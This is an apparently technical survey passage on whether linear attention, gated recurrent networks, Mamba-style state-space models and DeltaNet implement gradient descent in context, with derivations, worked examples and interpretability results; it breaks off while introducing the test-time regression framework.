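# In-context gradient descent in gated recurrent networks and state-space models

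## In-context regression, linear attention and recurrent networks

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to take on a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, can produce the missing translation. Because the weights don't change, any fitting to the examples has to happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that transformers do this fitting by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train neural networks. In this account, gradient descent runs inside the activations and fits a small temporary model to the examples.

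Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, use an operation called attention to relate each token to earlier tokens, all of which remain available. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and store information about the past in a fixed-size memory called the state. Mamba and other state-space models (SSMs) are recurrent in this sense. If in-context gradient descent depends on something unique to attention, there is no particular reason to expect it in Mamba. But it may depend only on multiplying one input-dependent quantity by another, which many recurrent networks also do.

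### The regression task

Natural language is a poor test bed for this question because nobody can write down the correct algorithm for a translation prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) instead trained transformers from scratch on mathematical functions. Each prompt has the form $(x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_q)$, and the model must predict $f(x_q)$. By their definition, a model learns a class of functions in context, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if its average loss over random functions from the class and random inputs is at most $\varepsilon$.

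Linear functions became the standard case. For every prompt, the experimenter draws a new weight vector $w$ and a set of inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions, usually from a standard Gaussian distribution, and sets $y_i = w^\top x_i$, sometimes with added noise. The model never receives $w$, which changes with each prompt, so it has to learn in training how to get the answer from the pairs instead of memorizing it. Garg and colleagues checked this for a transformer with 9.5 million parameters and $d = 20$. Its squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Picking the best of the 32 million weight vectors from its training would have given an error of about 0.2.

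Papers differ in how they feed the pairs to the model. In their main experiments, von Oswald and colleagues put each pair into one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and give the query as $(x_q, 0)$, with zero replacing the unknown answer. Garg and colleagues alternate, with $x_1$ as one token, $y_1$ as the next, and so on, which is closer to how text arrives. Gradient descent on this task needs the product of $y_i$ and $x_i$, so a model given alternating tokens must first bring the two together. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on alternating tokens, it matched one gradient step rather than two, and the first layer's output had become sensitive to the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer copying tokens to join the pairs and the second doing the regression. A recurrent network can join the pairs with less computation by mixing each token with its neighbours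 before anything enters the state. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (Tian, Sushma and colleagues, 2024) does this with a sliding window of three tokens, which holds $x_t$, $y_t$ and the next query $x_{t+1}$.

### One step of gradient descent

The derivation is short. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, start from the total squared error over the $N$ examples in the prompt and its gradient:

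$$E(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top w)^2, \qquad \nabla E(w) = -\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top w)\,x_i .$$

At $w = 0$ the predictions $x_i^\top w$ vanish and the gradient is just $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step against the gradient, with step size $\eta$, therefore lands on

$$w_1 = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y}_q = w_1^\top x_q = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

The second formula is the one to remember. The prediction is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. (Some papers average the loss instead of summing it, which only moves a factor of $1/N$ into $\eta$.)

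Suppose the hidden weights are $w = (2, 1)$ and the query is $x_q = (1, 2)$, so the right answer is 4. The prompt has three examples.

| $x_i$ | $y_i$ | $y_i x_i$ | Sum of $y_i x_i$ so far | $x_i^\top x_q$ | $y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 4) | 3 | 9 |

With $\eta = 1/3$, the step gives $w_1 = (5/3, 4/3)$ and a prediction of $13/3$, about 4.33. This matches the last column, which sums to 13 before multiplying by $\eta$. If the prompt had only the first two examples, $\eta = 1$ would recover $w$ exactly, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthonormal. The third input overlaps with both, and a single step from zero cannot correct for the overlap. Least squares corrects for it by inverting the matrix $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and would predict 4.

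So one-step gradient descent is a fairly weak learner. It works at all because, for standard Gaussian inputs, the average of $y_i x_i$ tends to $w$ as the number of examples grows. Garg and colleagues used this average as one of their baselines, and it did far worse than their 12-layer transformer, which came close to least squares. The one-step account applies to single layers, and a deep model must be using a better method on this task.

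### Linear attention computes the same sum

An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. The output at a given position is a sum of values, weighted by how well each key matches that position's query. Standard attention passes the matches through the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out:

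$$o = \sum_{i} v_i\,(k_i^\top q).$$

With $k_i = x_i$, $v_i = y_i$ and $q = x_q$, this is the one-step prediction, apart from the factor $\eta$. When each token holds a pair, the key and query matrices that achieve this keep only the $x$ part of the token, and the value matrix keeps only the $y$ part, multiplied by $\eta$.

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed such weights, then trained a single linear attention layer on regression prompts. Its predictions agreed with one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, for standard Gaussian inputs, any weights that minimise the training loss of one such layer implement one gradient step with a particular $\eta$. For inputs with a different covariance, the minimiser implements a preconditioned step, in which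 a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient. The layer cannot implement the optimal predictor because that requires a matrix inverse, and the layer can compute only low-degree products of its inputs.

### The same layer as a recurrence

Linear attention has a second form, and most of what follows depends on it. Since $v_i (k_i^\top q)$ equals $(v_i k_i^\top)\,q$, the layer can add up the matrices $v_i k_i^\top$ as tokens arrive and apply the total to a query whenever one comes:

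$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form to speed up text and image generation. It is faster because the state $S_t$ stays the same size however long the sequence grows. The paper's version also passes keys and queries through a feature map and divides by a running normaliser, but the regression literature usually omits both. The first equation writes to the state and the second reads from it. In the worked example, the fourth column of the table gives the state, which is (2, 0), then (2, 1), then (5, 4). This state is the weight vector $w_1$ before multiplication by $\eta$.

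Linear attention is therefore an existing example of a recurrent network that takes a gradient step in context. It is still an open question whether recurrences that were not designed as attention do the same.

An algorithm can read examples one at a time and still perform batch gradient descent, which sums the gradient over all examples before it changes the weights, so their order doesn't matter. Linear attention is in this category because what it writes never depends on what the state already holds. Online gradient descent updates the weights after each example, $w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - w_{t-1}^\top x_t)\,x_t$, so order matters. In a recurrent state, this amounts to the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and the current prediction. On the three examples above, with a step size of 1/2, online gradient descent predicts 4.25, but it predicts exactly 4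 if the second and third examples are swapped. In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "online gradient descent" more loosely, for a rule that shrinks the state by a fixed factor and then adds a multiple of $y_t x_t$. Order matters under that rule because later examples weigh more, but the added term doesn't depend on the prediction error, as it would in a true online gradient step.

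### State-space models, gates and Mamba

The plainest recurrent layer is the diagonal linear recurrence, in which every coordinate of the state $h_t$ decays at its own rate and receives a linear function of the current token $u_t$:

$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + B u_t ,$$

where $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. S4, the state-space model of Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, reaches a similar form from control theory. It begins with a continuous system, $h'(t) = A h(t) + B u(t)$ with output $Ch(t)$, and a step size $\Delta$ turns that into a rule for discrete tokens:

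$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} u_t, \qquad o_t = C h_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is a single number, because S4 runs a separate copy of the system for each channel (coordinate of the token vector). Because the coefficients are the same at every position, the layer can train as one long convolution with the filter $(C\bar{B}, C\bar{A}\bar{B}, C\bar{A}^2\bar{B}, \ldots)$, which suits parallel hardware.

Fixed coefficients also rule out in-context regression in a bare S4 layer. The unrolled output of the layer is $o_t = \sum_{j \le t} C\bar{A}^{t-j}\bar{B}\,u_j$, a weighted sum of past inputs whose weights are the same for every task, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that S4 cannot truly learn in context. In a purely linear layer, a given change in the query $x_q$ changes the output by the same amount whatever examples came before, whereas the task requires a change that depends on $w$. This argument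 does not apply to an S4 layer inside a network that also multiplies signals together.

Gating is the usual way to multiply signals. A gate takes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them elementwise, often after squashing one of them to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, as in $\sigma(W_m u_t) \odot W_x u_t$. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, study a stripped-down version without the sigmoid, with one gate before the recurrence and one after it:

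$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}(u_t), \quad o_t = D\, g^{\text{out}}(h_t), \quad g(z) = (W_m z) \odot (W_x z).$$

If $u_t$ contains a pair $(x_t, y_t)$, a row of one matrix can select $y_t$ while the matching row of the other selects a coordinate of $x_t$. Their product is one entry of $y_t x_t$, and a hidden-state coordinate with $\lambda = 1$ sums these entries over time without decay.

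Mamba, from Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, builds the multiplication into the recurrence itself. It keeps the S4 equations but computes the coefficients afresh from each token, a change that Gu and Dao call selection:

$$\Delta_t = \text{softplus}(w_\Delta^\top u_t + b_\Delta), \quad B_t = W_B u_t, \quad C_t = W_C u_t,$$

$$h_t^{(i)} = \exp(\Delta_t A)\, h_{t-1}^{(i)} + \Delta_t B_t\, u_t^{(i)}, \qquad o_t^{(i)} = C_t^\top h_t^{(i)} .$$

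The index $i$ runs over channels, softplus is a smooth function that keeps $\Delta_t$ positive, and $\Delta_t B_t$ is a common simplification of the exact write coefficient. The term $B_t u_t^{(i)}$ is a product of two functions of the same token. In the channel that carries $y$, this product can be $y_t x_t$, and $C_t$ can then serve as the attention query. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) extends the comparison with attention by unrolling the recurrence into a matrix of token-to-token weights.

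The decay factor $\exp(\Delta_t A)$ distinguishes Mamba from linear attention. Because $A$ is negative and $\Delta_t$ is positive, the factor is always below 1 (*LongMamba*, 2025), so the state loses some of its content at every token. Mamba therefore cannot keep an exact running sum, but it can approximate one when $\Delta_t$ is small. Jiang and colleagues set $\Delta_t = (\ln 2)/N$ in their analysis, which gives the oldest of $N$ examples about half the weight of the newest.

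A full Mamba block wraps this recurrence in further operations. With $u'$ for the block's input sequence, and leaving out the residual connection and normalisation, Ali and colleagues write it as

$$u = \text{SiLU}(\text{Conv1D}(\text{Linear}(u'))), \quad z = \text{SiLU}(\text{Linear}(u')), \quad \text{output} = \text{Linear}(\text{SSM}(u) \odot z).$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity applied to each number separately. Conv1D is the short convolution, a small filter that blends each token with the few before it, which makes it well suited to combining alternating $x$ and $y$ tokens. The factor $z$ is an output gate.

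Output gates and selection are both multiplicative, but they are not interchangeable. The output gate acts after the recurrence has mixed the tokens, while selection changes the mixing. Gu and Dao compared them on a copying task in which the relevant tokens sit at random positions among filler. S4 inside Mamba's gated block reached 56.4% accuracy, and the selective layer without a gate reached 97.0%. One-step gradient descent for regression may well need less than this copying task does. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) defines a class of SSMs with gated writes and reads but a fixed decay, and studies regression in both these and selective SSMs.

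### Four claims

"Mamba learns in context by gradient descent" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) makes this criticism of work on transformers, arguing that results about what some set of weights can do had been treated as results about real language models. It helps to distinguish four claims, from weakest to strongest.

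1. The architecture can represent the algorithm. Some setting of the weights makes the forward pass equal to gradient descent, and a proof consists of writing the weights down. Training might never find them.

2. A trained model's predictions match those of the algorithm. The evidence is a comparison of outputs on fresh prompts. This is easy to measure but not decisive, since different algorithms can give nearly the same answers on the prompts in the test. Von Oswald and colleagues raised the problem about their own comparison, and went on to inspect the weights for that reason.

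3. The model's weights, or its function over all possible inputs, match the algorithm. Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated recurrent network to imitate a linear attention layer and got the loss down to about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which they still did not accept as proof that the two compute the same function. Their network uses only sums and products, so its processing of each token is a polynomial, and they could compare its coefficients with those of the attention layer.

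4. A pretrained language model uses the algorithm. Such a model has trained on text rather than on regression prompts, and its in-context learning is a by-product. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a transformer, and found that its answers shift with the order of the examples, which batch gradient descent cannot produce. Its weights are also nowhere near as sparse as the hand-built construction, whose key and query matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros at that size. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis. The order argument has less force against online gradient descent, and their direct comparisons set in-context learning against fine-tuning of the model or of chosen parts of it. A small linear predictor somewhere in the activations, which is what the regression results describe, could escape a test of that kind.

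## Writing Mamba as an attention matrix

The simplest evidence that Mamba could take a gradient step in context is algebraic. Its recurrence can be rewritten as a matrix of token-to-token weights that multiplies the whole input sequence at once, as attention does. With the right keys, values and queries, the last row of that matrix gives the prediction after one gradient step, except that older examples get less weight. The algebra is exact, but how much it proves is unclear because layers that cannot learn in context also have a matrix form.

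### Unrolling the recurrence

Take a single channel, so that the input $u_t$ and output $o_t$ are numbers and the state $h_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers. For now, let one factor $a_t$ shrink the whole state:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad o_t = C_t^\top h_t .$$

Starting from an empty state, $h_1 = B_1 u_1$, then $h_2 = a_2 B_1 u_1 + B_2 u_2$, then $h_3 = a_3 a_2 B_1 u_1 + a_3 B_2 u_2 + B_3 u_3$. Each token enters the state once, and every later decay factor then shrinks its contribution. Reading the state with $C_i$ gives

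$$o = M u, \qquad M_{ij} = (C_i^\top B_j) \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k \quad (j \le i),$$

with zeros above the diagonal, because no token can draw on later ones. $C_i$ has the role of attention's query, $B_j$ of the key and $u_j$ of the value.

Here are three tokens with a two-number state. To keep the example small, $C_t$ equals $B_t$.

| Token | $B_t = C_t$ | $u_t$ | $a_t$ | $h_t$ | $o_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
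| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | – | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | (4, 3) | 7 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | (3.2, 2.4) | 8 |

The matrix for the same sequence is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For instance, the bottom-left entry is the product of $C_3^\top B_1 = 1$ and the two decays, $0.5$ and $0.8$. Multiplying the last row by $u = (2, 3, 0)$ gives $0.8 + 7.2 + 0 = 8$, the same value as the recurrence.

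### Structured state space duality

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) develops this correspondence into a general theory called structured state space duality. In the general case, a matrix $A_t$ replaces the factor $a_t$, and the entries become $M_{ij} = C_i^\top A_i \cdots A_{j+1} B_j$. Information from earlier tokens reaches later ones only through the $N$ numbers in the state, so every block of $M$ on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. Such a matrix is called $N$-semiseparable, and Dao and Gu show that running an SSM with state size $N$ is the same operation as multiplying by one. For regression, a layer that stores inputs of dimension $d$ as its keys therefore needs $N$ to be at least $d$.

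Their new architecture, Mamba-2, uses the simple case from the example, where $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ times the identity matrix. The decays then separate from the dot products:

$$M = L \circ (C B^\top), \qquad L_{ij} = a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and the rows of $C$ and $B$ are the vectors $C_i$ and $B_j$. If every $a_t$ is 1, $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal, and the layer is plain linear attention. Mamba-2 is therefore linear attention with a decay mask whose entries depend on the tokens. One mask serves a whole head, typically of 64 or 128 channels. The successor architecture in *Mamba-3* (2026) has the same form, but its mask multiplies the decay by a narrow convolution that spans two neighbouring tokens.

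The two forms compute the same numbers. The quadratic form computes all of $M$ and multiplies by it, which takes on the order of $T^2 N$ operations for $T$ tokens when a head has $N$ channels. The recurrent form carries the state forward and takes about $T N^2$ operations. Dao and Gu's training algorithm cuts the sequence into chunks, uses the quadratic form inside each chunk and passes a state between chunks. It runs 2 to 8 times faster than the original Mamba's scan. They also prove a converse, that any masked attention layer that can run as a recurrence of bounded order must have a semiseparable mask.

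Whether a layer in this family is attention or a recurrence depends partly on which algorithm the programmer chose. Dao and Gu emphasise that the family excludes softmax attention, whose exponential weights have no finite-dimensional feature map. The duality therefore connects Mamba-2 to the linear layers for which von Oswald and colleagues derived in-context gradient descent, but not to the attention in most language models.

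### One matrix per channel in the original Mamba

The original Mamba, often called Mamba-1, is messier. Its channels share $B_t$ and $C_t$, but each channel $c$ has its own step size $\Delta_t^{(c)}$ and its own diagonal matrix $A^{(c)}$, which gives the $N$ coordinates of the state different rates of decay. (The simplified equations earlier used one step size for all channels.) Unrolling one channel gives

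$$M^{(c)}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\, B_j[m]\; \Delta_j^{(c)} \exp\Big(A^{(c)}_m \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k^{(c)}\Big).$$

The decay is now inside the sum over coordinates, so it no longer factors out as a single mask. Each channel has its own matrix, which is a sum of $N$ matrices. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer produces about $100N$ times as many attention matrices as a transformer layer. Their example is a small vision model with 384 channels, compared with 3 attention heads in the comparable transformer.

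Dao and Gu accept Mamba-2's loss of flexibility because it makes the layer much easier to compute on modern hardware, even though the two versions need the same amount of computation in theory. *On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the duality to diagonal matrices like Mamba-1's, which can follow several time scales at once, and gives an exact condition for when a recurrence has a masked-attention form.

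### A gradient step with a discount

The three tokens in the worked example were a regression prompt. The first two are examples from the earlier table, with the input $x$ as $B$ and the answer $y$ as $u$, and the third is the query $(1, 2)$ with a zero for its unknown answer. In general, set $B_j = x_j$ and $u_j = y_j$ for the examples, and $C_q = x_q$ for the query at position $q$. The query's output is then

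$$o_q = \sum_{j} \beta_j\, y_j\,(x_j^\top x_q), \qquad \beta_j = \prod_{k=j+1}^{q} a_k .$$

Without the factors $\beta_j$, this is the one-step prediction with $\eta = 1$. With them it is still a gradient step, on a slightly different loss. Weight each example's squared error by $\beta_j$:

$$E_\beta(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_j \beta_j\,(y_j - x_j^\top w)^2, \qquad -\nabla E_\beta(0) = \sum_j \beta_j\, y_j x_j .$$

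The right-hand side is exactly the state that the layer holds when the query arrives. In the example the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, and the output is 8, where an undiscounted sum would give 11. (The right answer is 4, so $\eta = 1/2$ would make the discounted prediction perfect, but that is an accident of the numbers.)

The weights $\beta_j$ differ from layer to layer. *Chimera* (2025) gives the decay and write coefficients of three related layers, and the last column of the table below follows from them. RetNet is a variant of linear attention with a fixed decay.

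| Layer | Decay $a_t$ | Scale of the write | Weight $\beta_j$ of example $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RetNet | $\gamma$ | 1 | $\gamma^{\,q-j}$ |
| Mamba-2 | $e^{-\Delta_t}$ | $\Delta_t$ | $\Delta_j\, e^{-(\Delta_{j+1} + \cdots + \Delta_q)}$ |

In Mamba-2, a larger $\Delta$ makes a token both write more strongly to the state and erase more of what came before. The layer could therefore skip filler tokens by giving them a $\Delta$ near zero, which leaves the state almost unchanged.

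The discount hurts the estimate of $w$ much less if $\Delta$ shrinks as prompts get longer. If $\Delta$ is 0.1 at every token, each step removes about 10% of the state. For standard Gaussian inputs, the layer's estimate, after rescaling, is then as noisy as a plain average over 20 examples, however long the prompt. Jiang and colleagues instead set $\Delta = (\ln 2)/N$ for a prompt of $N$ examples, which makes the estimate about as good as a plain average over 96% of them.

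In Mamba-1, the coordinates of the state decay at different rates, so each coordinate of the estimated $w$ has its own discount. The update is a sum of per-example gradients, each rescaled by its own diagonal matrix, and the loss is no longer a single weighted squared error.

The identity requires each token to hold a full $(x, y)$ pair, because $B_j$ and $u_j$ both come from token $j$. If $x$ and $y$ arrive in alternating tokens, the short convolution would first have to join them. The learned matrices must also separate $x$ from $y$, as in linear attention. Such weights exist, but the identity does not show whether training reaches them.

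### Matrices from trained models

Ali and colleagues computed these matrices for trained networks without retraining them. They ran the model on an input, took the values of $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ computed at each token, and substituted them into the formula for every layer and channel. The resulting matrices represent the recurrence itself exactly.

For language, they compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160m, a transformer. Both had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They plotted attention maps for the first 64 tokens of passages from LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. The maps look alike, and in both models links between distant tokens show up mainly in the deeper layers. However, the comparison was made by eye, and the plots use the absolute values of Mamba's entries. They therefore can't show whether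 Mamba's weights have the sign that the gradient-descent account requires, and the weight in that account, $x_j^\top x_q$, is negative about half the time when inputs are Gaussian.

In numerical tests on film reviews, the researchers revealed or hid words in order of relevance, and Mamba's maps did about as well as those of BERT, a transformer. The other three tests use image classifiers. The first blacks out pixels from the most to the least relevant according to the map and measures the classifier's accuracy. A good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so a low score is better. The second blacks out the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is better. In the third, the researchers turn the map into an outline of the main object and count the pixels that agree with human labels.

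These first matrices cover only the recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the rest of the Mamba block:

$$H = G\, M\, Z\, K .$$

$K$ is the short convolution written as a matrix. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix for the SiLU activation that follows it. The activation can be written this way because $\text{SiLU}(z) = \sigma(z)\,z$, so it rescales each number by $\sigma(z)$. $G$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the values of the output gate.

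The table compares the image scores of both versions with those of a transformer of similar size. "Raw" maps are the unmodified matrices, "rollout" multiplies them across layers, and "attribution" also uses gradients of the predicted class.

| Test | Map | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Raw | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
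| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | Raw | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Object outline, pixel accuracy (%) | Raw | 67.6 | 67.7 | 59.7 |
| | Rollout | 71.0 | 76.4 | 66.8 |
| | Attribution | 74.7 | 79.6 | 79.3 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank models, since the scores are meant to compare maps of the same model. In that comparison, the whole-block version scores higher in every row, though only barely on raw outlines. Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of their formula one at a time. Outline accuracy fell from 79.6% to 75.1% without the gate and to 70.0% without the convolution. Keeping the recurrence alone gave 72.4%. Evidently, much of Mamba's processing of its tokens happens outside the matrix $M$,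 and regression on alternating tokens would also rely on the convolution. However, these tests measure whether the maps find influential pixels, which a map could do perfectly in a model that never does anything like gradient descent.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, point out that a 370-million-parameter Mamba has 48 layers with 1,024 channels each, so a single prompt produces about 49,000 maps, too many to use easily even if each is accurate. An entry in a map is also a poor guide to a token's influence, because the value it multiplies may be tiny and because the gate and output projection come afterwards. Their method, LaTIM, takes the layer's output at position $i$, after the convolution, gate and output projection, and splits it into a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token. The length of each vector gives one score per pair of tokens for the whole layer.

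The split is not quite exact, because the convolution blends neighbouring tokens before the SiLU activation, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each part separately, an approximation that had the smallest error of those they tried. When they removed the SiLU from a Mamba-2 model and trained it further, the error vanished and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale).

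They tested the scores on tasks where the right answer is known. Small models learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, so the map should show a diagonal linking each source token to its copy. For Mamba-2, average precision at recovering the diagonal was 0.49 with the hidden attention matrices and 0.86 with LaTIM. For Mamba-1 the gain was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.41, or to 0.47 with a different way of scoring the vectors. On German-to-English translation with a 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, the word-alignment error, measured against human-made alignments, fell from 0.85 to 0.44. These results make LaTIM the better tool for finding which tokens matter. But the length of a vector has no sign, so a check for gradient descent would have to compare the vectors themselves with $y_j\,(x_j^\top x_q)$.

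### What the matrix form proves

S4 can also be written as an attention matrix, but its entries depend only on the distance between two tokens. Its last row is the same for every query and set of examples, so it cannot contain $x_j^\top x_q$. Since a bare S4 layer cannot do in-context regression, having an attention matrix does not show that a layer can learn in context.

Ali and colleagues prove that S4 and several of its relatives mix tokens in a fixed way, while the mixing in selective SSMs depends on the data. They hypothesize, but do not test, that this dependence is crucial for in-context learning at the level of transformers. It is plausibly necessary for a single layer, since the regression weights depend on content. But it can't be sufficient, because a Mamba layer with random, untrained weights also has a matrix that changes with every prompt, and there is no reason for that matrix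 to contain anything useful about $w$.

Another theorem in the paper states that one Mamba channel can express every function that one transformer head can. However, the proof leaves out the softmax and sets the decay to 1, so it establishes only the known equality with linear attention.

Adding the convolution and gate makes the matrix more faithful to the block, but its existence less informative. The trick that turns SiLU into a diagonal matrix works for almost any elementwise function that maps zero to zero, so a great many nonlinear blocks have a matrix of this kind. Each matrix describes the block on only one input, because changing a word also changes the keys, decays and gates. In the gradient-descent setting, by contrast, changing an answer $y_j$ does not change any entry in the row, and the prediction changes in proportion to the change in $y_j$. This property is much more specific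 and could be tested directly. A single layer's matrix also leaves out what later layers do with its output.

The discounted-gradient identity establishes the first of the four claims, that a Mamba layer can represent a gradient step, up to the discount. It also shows that what the layer writes to its state never depends on what the state already holds, so the layer cannot correct an earlier estimate.

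Some recurrences do make that correction, but they can't be written in the mask form. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) classifies linear recurrences by whether one fixed change of coordinates makes all their transition matrices diagonal. This requires the matrices to commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Mamba and its successors can be diagonalized this way. DeltaNet, a recurrent layer built on the delta rule, generally can't, because its transition matrices depend on the keys and do not commute. It still unrolls into a token-to-token matrix, but no fixed change of coordinates reduces its memory of the past to separate decay factors.

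## DeltaNet: a recurrence whose state update is a gradient step

Unlike linear attention and Mamba, DeltaNet corrects what its state already holds. It uses the new key to read a value from the state, then writes only the difference between that value and the new one. This write is exactly one step of gradient descent on a squared error, whether or not the layer has been trained. DeltaNet is thus the clearest case of gradient descent inside a recurrent network. However, it provides limited evidence about in-context learning, because the gradient step is built into the architecture and the error is computed on keys and values, which need not be the user's examples.

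### Deriving the delta rule

Suppose that reading the state $S$ with a key $k$ should return the value $v$. The squared error for this one pair, and its gradient, are

$$L(S) = \tfrac12\, \|S k - v\|^2, \qquad \nabla L(S) = (S k - v)\,k^\top .$$

One gradient step from the previous state, with step size $\beta_t$, gives the delta rule:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1} k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

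Collecting the terms in $S_{t-1}$ gives $S_t = S_{t-1} P_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, where the matrix $P_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ erases part of the value stored in the state for the key $k_t$.

From here on, $\beta_t$ is a step size, not the discount weight of the previous section. The layer computes $\beta_t$ from the current token and keeps it between 0 and 1. If the key has length 1, reading the new state with $k_t$ returns $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old state's output plus $\beta_t$ times the new value. At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old output, and at $\beta_t = 0$ the state doesn't change. Reads with keys orthogonal to $k_t$ stay the same for any $\beta_t$.

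The additive write of linear attention is also a gradient step, but on the linear loss $-v^\top S k$. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, point out that the gradient of this loss, $-v k^\top$, is the same however wrong the current prediction is, and offer this as an intuitive reason why linear attention retrieves less well. The linear loss also has no minimum. If the same key-value pair arrives twice, linear attention returns twice the value, whereas the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ and a key of length 1 changes nothing the second time.

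This is consistent with the earlier result that linear attention takes a gradient step on the squared error, because the squared error and the linear loss have the same gradient at $S = 0$, where the prediction is zero. Starting from zero, one batch step on the squared error therefore reaches the same state as a series of online steps on the linear loss, and linear attention ends in that state. The two gradients differ only at a nonzero state, which is where DeltaNet computes its gradient for every token after the first.

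Any layer that adds a matrix $\Delta$ to its state is taking a gradient step on the linear loss $-\langle S, \Delta \rangle$, so we learn little from just calling an update a gradient step. The description is more informative for the delta rule because its loss has a minimum, where the state returns the right value.

For example, suppose the overlapping keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, are paired with the values 1 and 2. Because the values are single numbers, the state is a row of two numbers. After the first pair, both rules give the state $(1, 0)$. Reading this state with the second key returns 0.6, so the error is 1.4, and the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ adds $1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$. The additive rule adds $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$.

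| Method | Final state | Recall of the first value (1) | Recall of the second value (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive write | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 |
| Least squares | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 |

The delta rule recalls the latest pair exactly, but its update makes recall of the first less accurate. With the pairs in the opposite order, the state ends at $(1, 1.6)$ and recalls 1 and 1.88, which is much better overall. More passes through the pairs in the original order would also help, but a recurrent layer reads its prompt only once. Each extra pass would multiply the remaining error on the first pair by 0.36, the square of the overlap between the keys, reducing it from 0.84 to 0.30 and then 0.11.

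### Sequence layers as regression methods

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, put these layers and many others into one frame. A layer memorises by fitting a function $m$ from keys to values, and it retrieves by applying $m$ to a query:

$$m_t \approx \arg\min_{m} \tfrac12 \sum_{i \le t} \gamma_i\, \|v_i - m(k_i)\|^2, \qquad o_t = m_t(q_t).$$

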